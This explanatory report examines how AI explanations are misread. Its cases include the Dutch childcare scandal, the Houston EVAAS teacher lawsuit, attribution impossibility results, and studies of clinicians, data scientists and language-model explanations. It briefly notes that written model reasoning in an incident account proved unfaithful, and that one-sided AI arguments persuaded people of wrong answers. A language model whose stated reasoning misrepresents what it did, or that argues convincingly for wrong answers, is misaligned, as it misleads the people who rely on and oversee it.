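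Explaining the score would not have changed what happened after an official opened a file. Officials often demanded all the money back because of small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and for years the courts accepted this strict interpretation of the law. The administration also accused many parents after investigating their childcare agencies, without relying on the risk model. These parents needed to see the evidence against them, but some who asked for their files received pages with much of the text blacked out.

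Even staff at the administration who understood the problem could not always stop it. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser there, wrote in an internal memo that the administration had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but it did not follow her advice.

### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, software from SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers with a result below −2 were placed in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective.

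SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see it. The teachers' union sued. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the judge noted that the district had given teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. It had not given them enough information to check their scores. Even the union's expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores.

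A small error could change a teacher's category. Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average. Dividing by a standard error of 1.51 would give the teacher a figure of −1.99, while dividing by 1.49 would give −2.01, which is in the lowest category. The teacher could not check which figure was right.

The judge compared the case to that of two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had ruled in their favour because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. A description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Likewise, the judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no fair opportunity to challenge their scores. He wrote that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, and he did not order SAS to reveal its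 secrets.

He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that EVAAS was so irrational that using it was unconstitutional. One of the union's experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The case never went to trial. The district settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*) and agreed to stop using the method (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*).

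A better explanation of each score might have helped teachers notice obvious mistakes, such as the inclusion of a student they had never taught. A counterfactual might have shown them how much more growth their students needed for a higher rating. But they would have had to trust that SAS had calculated both correctly. Because EVAAS compared teachers with one another, checking one score required the data behind all of them.

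Even if an explanation had revealed a definite error in a teacher's score, the teacher would have had no prompt way to get it corrected. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everybody else's results.

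## How explanations are misread, and the harm that follows

The Houston teachers had too little information to check their scores. But people who do receive an explanation may conclude more from it than it supports and become more confident in a mistake. Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results. In many of them, people who saw an explanation became more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations helped more when they made the answer easier to check.

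### Four common misreadings

An explanation method produces numbers, a picture or text, which somebody has to interpret. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called this the "interpretability gap" in a 2021 article on health care. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) quote that article in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Readers tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions.

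Some people assume that an input highlighted by an attribution causes the outcome in the world. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, and *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that one of its strong predictors of imminent death was a visit from a priest. An attribution that highlights the visit may be faithful to the model, but keeping the priest away would not save the patient. The mistake is harder to notice when the input is a drug or a blood test. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume causality when an explanation reflects only a correlation.

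People can easily mistake the region a heatmap highlights for the reason behind the model's prediction. Suppose a doctor sees a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, and the model's heatmap highlights the same part of the lung. The doctor may think the model has recognised the patch as pneumonia, when it has responded to a medical tube that crosses the patch.

People also generalise from one case to the whole model. A doctor might learn that being 43 lowered one patient's predicted risk of heart disease and assume it does the same for other patients of that age. In an example from Günther and colleagues, age had positive attributions for some patients and negative ones for others, even though the patients were similar and nearly the same age.

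People may assume a model is good simply because it comes with an explanation. In an experiment by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020), one data scientist trusted an explanation tool partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

### What attributions cannot establish

Even someone who knows how an attribution method works can look to it for information it doesn't provide. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, which has five equally common levels, and an applicant is at level 3. Because income is the only input, its Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. The table shows the scores four possible models would give at each level.

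| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (applicant) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rising | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Falling | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Peaked | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | +10 |

Income can matter even when an attribution of 0 seems to mean that it doesn't. Earning more would raise the applicant's score under the rising model and lower it under the falling one. Under the peaked model, income has a positive attribution, but moving up to level 4 would lower the score from 60 to 50.

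Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

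Suppose someone uses only an attribution to decide whether a model's score rises with income near the applicant's level. Sensitivity is their chance of recognising a model whose score does rise, and specificity is their chance of correctly ruling out one whose score falls. If each is measured on the model that is hardest to judge, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works because a flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still produce the same attribution, as long as its behaviour elsewhere compensates. Neural networks are usually flexible enough for this. The result doesn't apply to a model known to be linear, because dividing the attribution by the applicant's distance from the average gives the weight.

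Since the theorem concerns the worst case, attributions might still work well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

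Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The lender could calculate the applicant's score at income level 4. Their result doesn't undermine the discovery of the source tag on the horse photos, because the researchers who found it confirmed it by editing the photos.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on either one, so their order in the ranking can change when developers retrain the model.

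### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes.

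In one study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Participants judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

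| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate than they had been without AI. With that model, participants who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw none, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be chance. Explanations may have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or slightly worsened the loss, but the study is good evidence that they did not restore all of it.

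Image explanations may add little even when the model's predictions help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on other kinds of medical image explanation is weak.

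### Data scientists who trusted their tools

Clinicians rarely have training in explanation methods, but data scientists misread them too. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also had a tutorial and one of two explanation tools, either SHAP or a display of a generalised additive model. A generalised additive model has a built-in explanation because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

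The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the model's predictions. Only four participants found the spike suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, and only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under several names.

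On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, but they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they were paying some attention to the content. But it didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably. Many relied on their experience or on the model's accuracy, and some made up stories to justify what the charts showed.

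Participants who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This supports the case for built-in explanations, although users of both tools trusted them too much.

### Making answers cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who accept an AI's wrong answer have often decided that checking it isn't worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may accept the answer without checking. They should be less likely to do this when an explanation makes checking much easier.

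To test this, the researchers ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), which take a lot of work to solve unaided, they accepted fewer with the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them took too much effort. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned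 them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These experiments show that explanations don't always increase over-reliance. But a path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it contains everything needed to check the answer. A heatmap on a chest X-ray doesn't let a doctor verify a diagnosis in the same way. This may be why the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment benefited so little.

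### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write an argument that a person can check step by step, but it can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 people answers to eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

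| Information shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3%.

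Arguments for and against gave the best balance. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point drop in how often they accepted them could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is clearer that people misjudged what the explanations were. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, using only the question and the answer. Yet in 83% of cases people said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own reasoning.

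Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

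The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. Of four groups of 20 people, the one that saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while the one that also saw explanations by a language model scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the group without them.

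Readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question, which may explain the improvement. But that can't be the whole reason, because explanations written by experts raised the score only to 55.5%. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Written reasoning also helped in the largest recent medical trial of this kind. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step explanations by GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy compared with having no AI.

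Spitzer and colleagues say the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for those who saw step-by-step explanations and 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. But that comparison left out many cases, and an analysis of all the cases, adjusted for the model's errors, still found a benefit from step-by-step explanations.

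Other recent experiments had less encouraging results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations did not improve average accuracy, and they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people were worse at detecting an AI's errors with a language model's explanation than with other supporting information.

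### Measured errors and documented harm

The experiments used case descriptions instead of real patients, so participants' answers affected no one's treatment. Their mistakes could hurt people if clinicians and data scientists made them at work. Documenting actual harm would require knowing which explanation a clinician saw, what they would have decided without it and what happened to the patient. None of these studies collected that information, so they can't show how often misread explanations injure patients.

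People draw doubtful conclusions from explanations in real work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility for clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Shapley values don't generally support that inference, as the income example shows, but this doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong or that any patient was harmed.

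In its first account of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic took Claude's written reasoning too much at face value, and it later had to publicly withdraw its interpretation. The Dutch childcare scandal caused far more serious harm, but it is not a case of misreading an explanation, because the officials who received the high-risk cases had none.

### Remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other is to help them understand how reliable the system is. Researchers have tested several versions of both.

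| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Making people wait or think before they see the AI's explanation | People accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones |
| Adding clickable sources to a language model's answers | People relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones |
| Giving arguments for and against an answer | Promising in one small study, but the difference could be chance |
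| Showing the AI's probability for each possible answer | No significant gain in accuracy in two small studies |
| Marking the point where an explanation fails | No wrong answers accepted by 15 people solving mazes |
| Explanation Cards | No user studies yet |

The result for sources comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. But according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), the same research found that both sources and explanations can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

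Remedies that require more thought may be unpopular. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with less effective ones.

In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed Explanation Cards, which deal with misreading more directly. The organisation that provides an explanation tests which conclusions the explanation supports and states them on the card in plain language. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refuses a loan, and the applicant is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants might change the decision.

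For SHAP, the researchers made a card for a doctor who wants to know how a patient's age affects the predicted risk of heart disease. Its chart is based on the 50 most similar patients in the data. The method works as follows:

1. Plot each patient's attribution for age, and fit a curve that shows how it changes with age.
2. Change each patient's age, leave everything else the same and record how the prediction changes.
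3. Draw lines around the curve to show the largest and smallest changes.

If the lines are close together, the curve is a good guide to how the prediction would change if the patient were older. If they are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use it that way. In one example, the attributions rose with age, but making the patient older lowered the predicted risk, because the effects of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, could also depend on age.

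These cards address one cause of misreading, and they make the provider responsible for saying what an explanation means. Günther and colleagues think they could also help organisations meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. But a card can only be as reliable as the provider's tests, and it gives people more to read. In the maze experiments, accurate written directions didn't help. Researchers still need to find out whether loan applicants and doctors who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions than those who receive the explanation alone.
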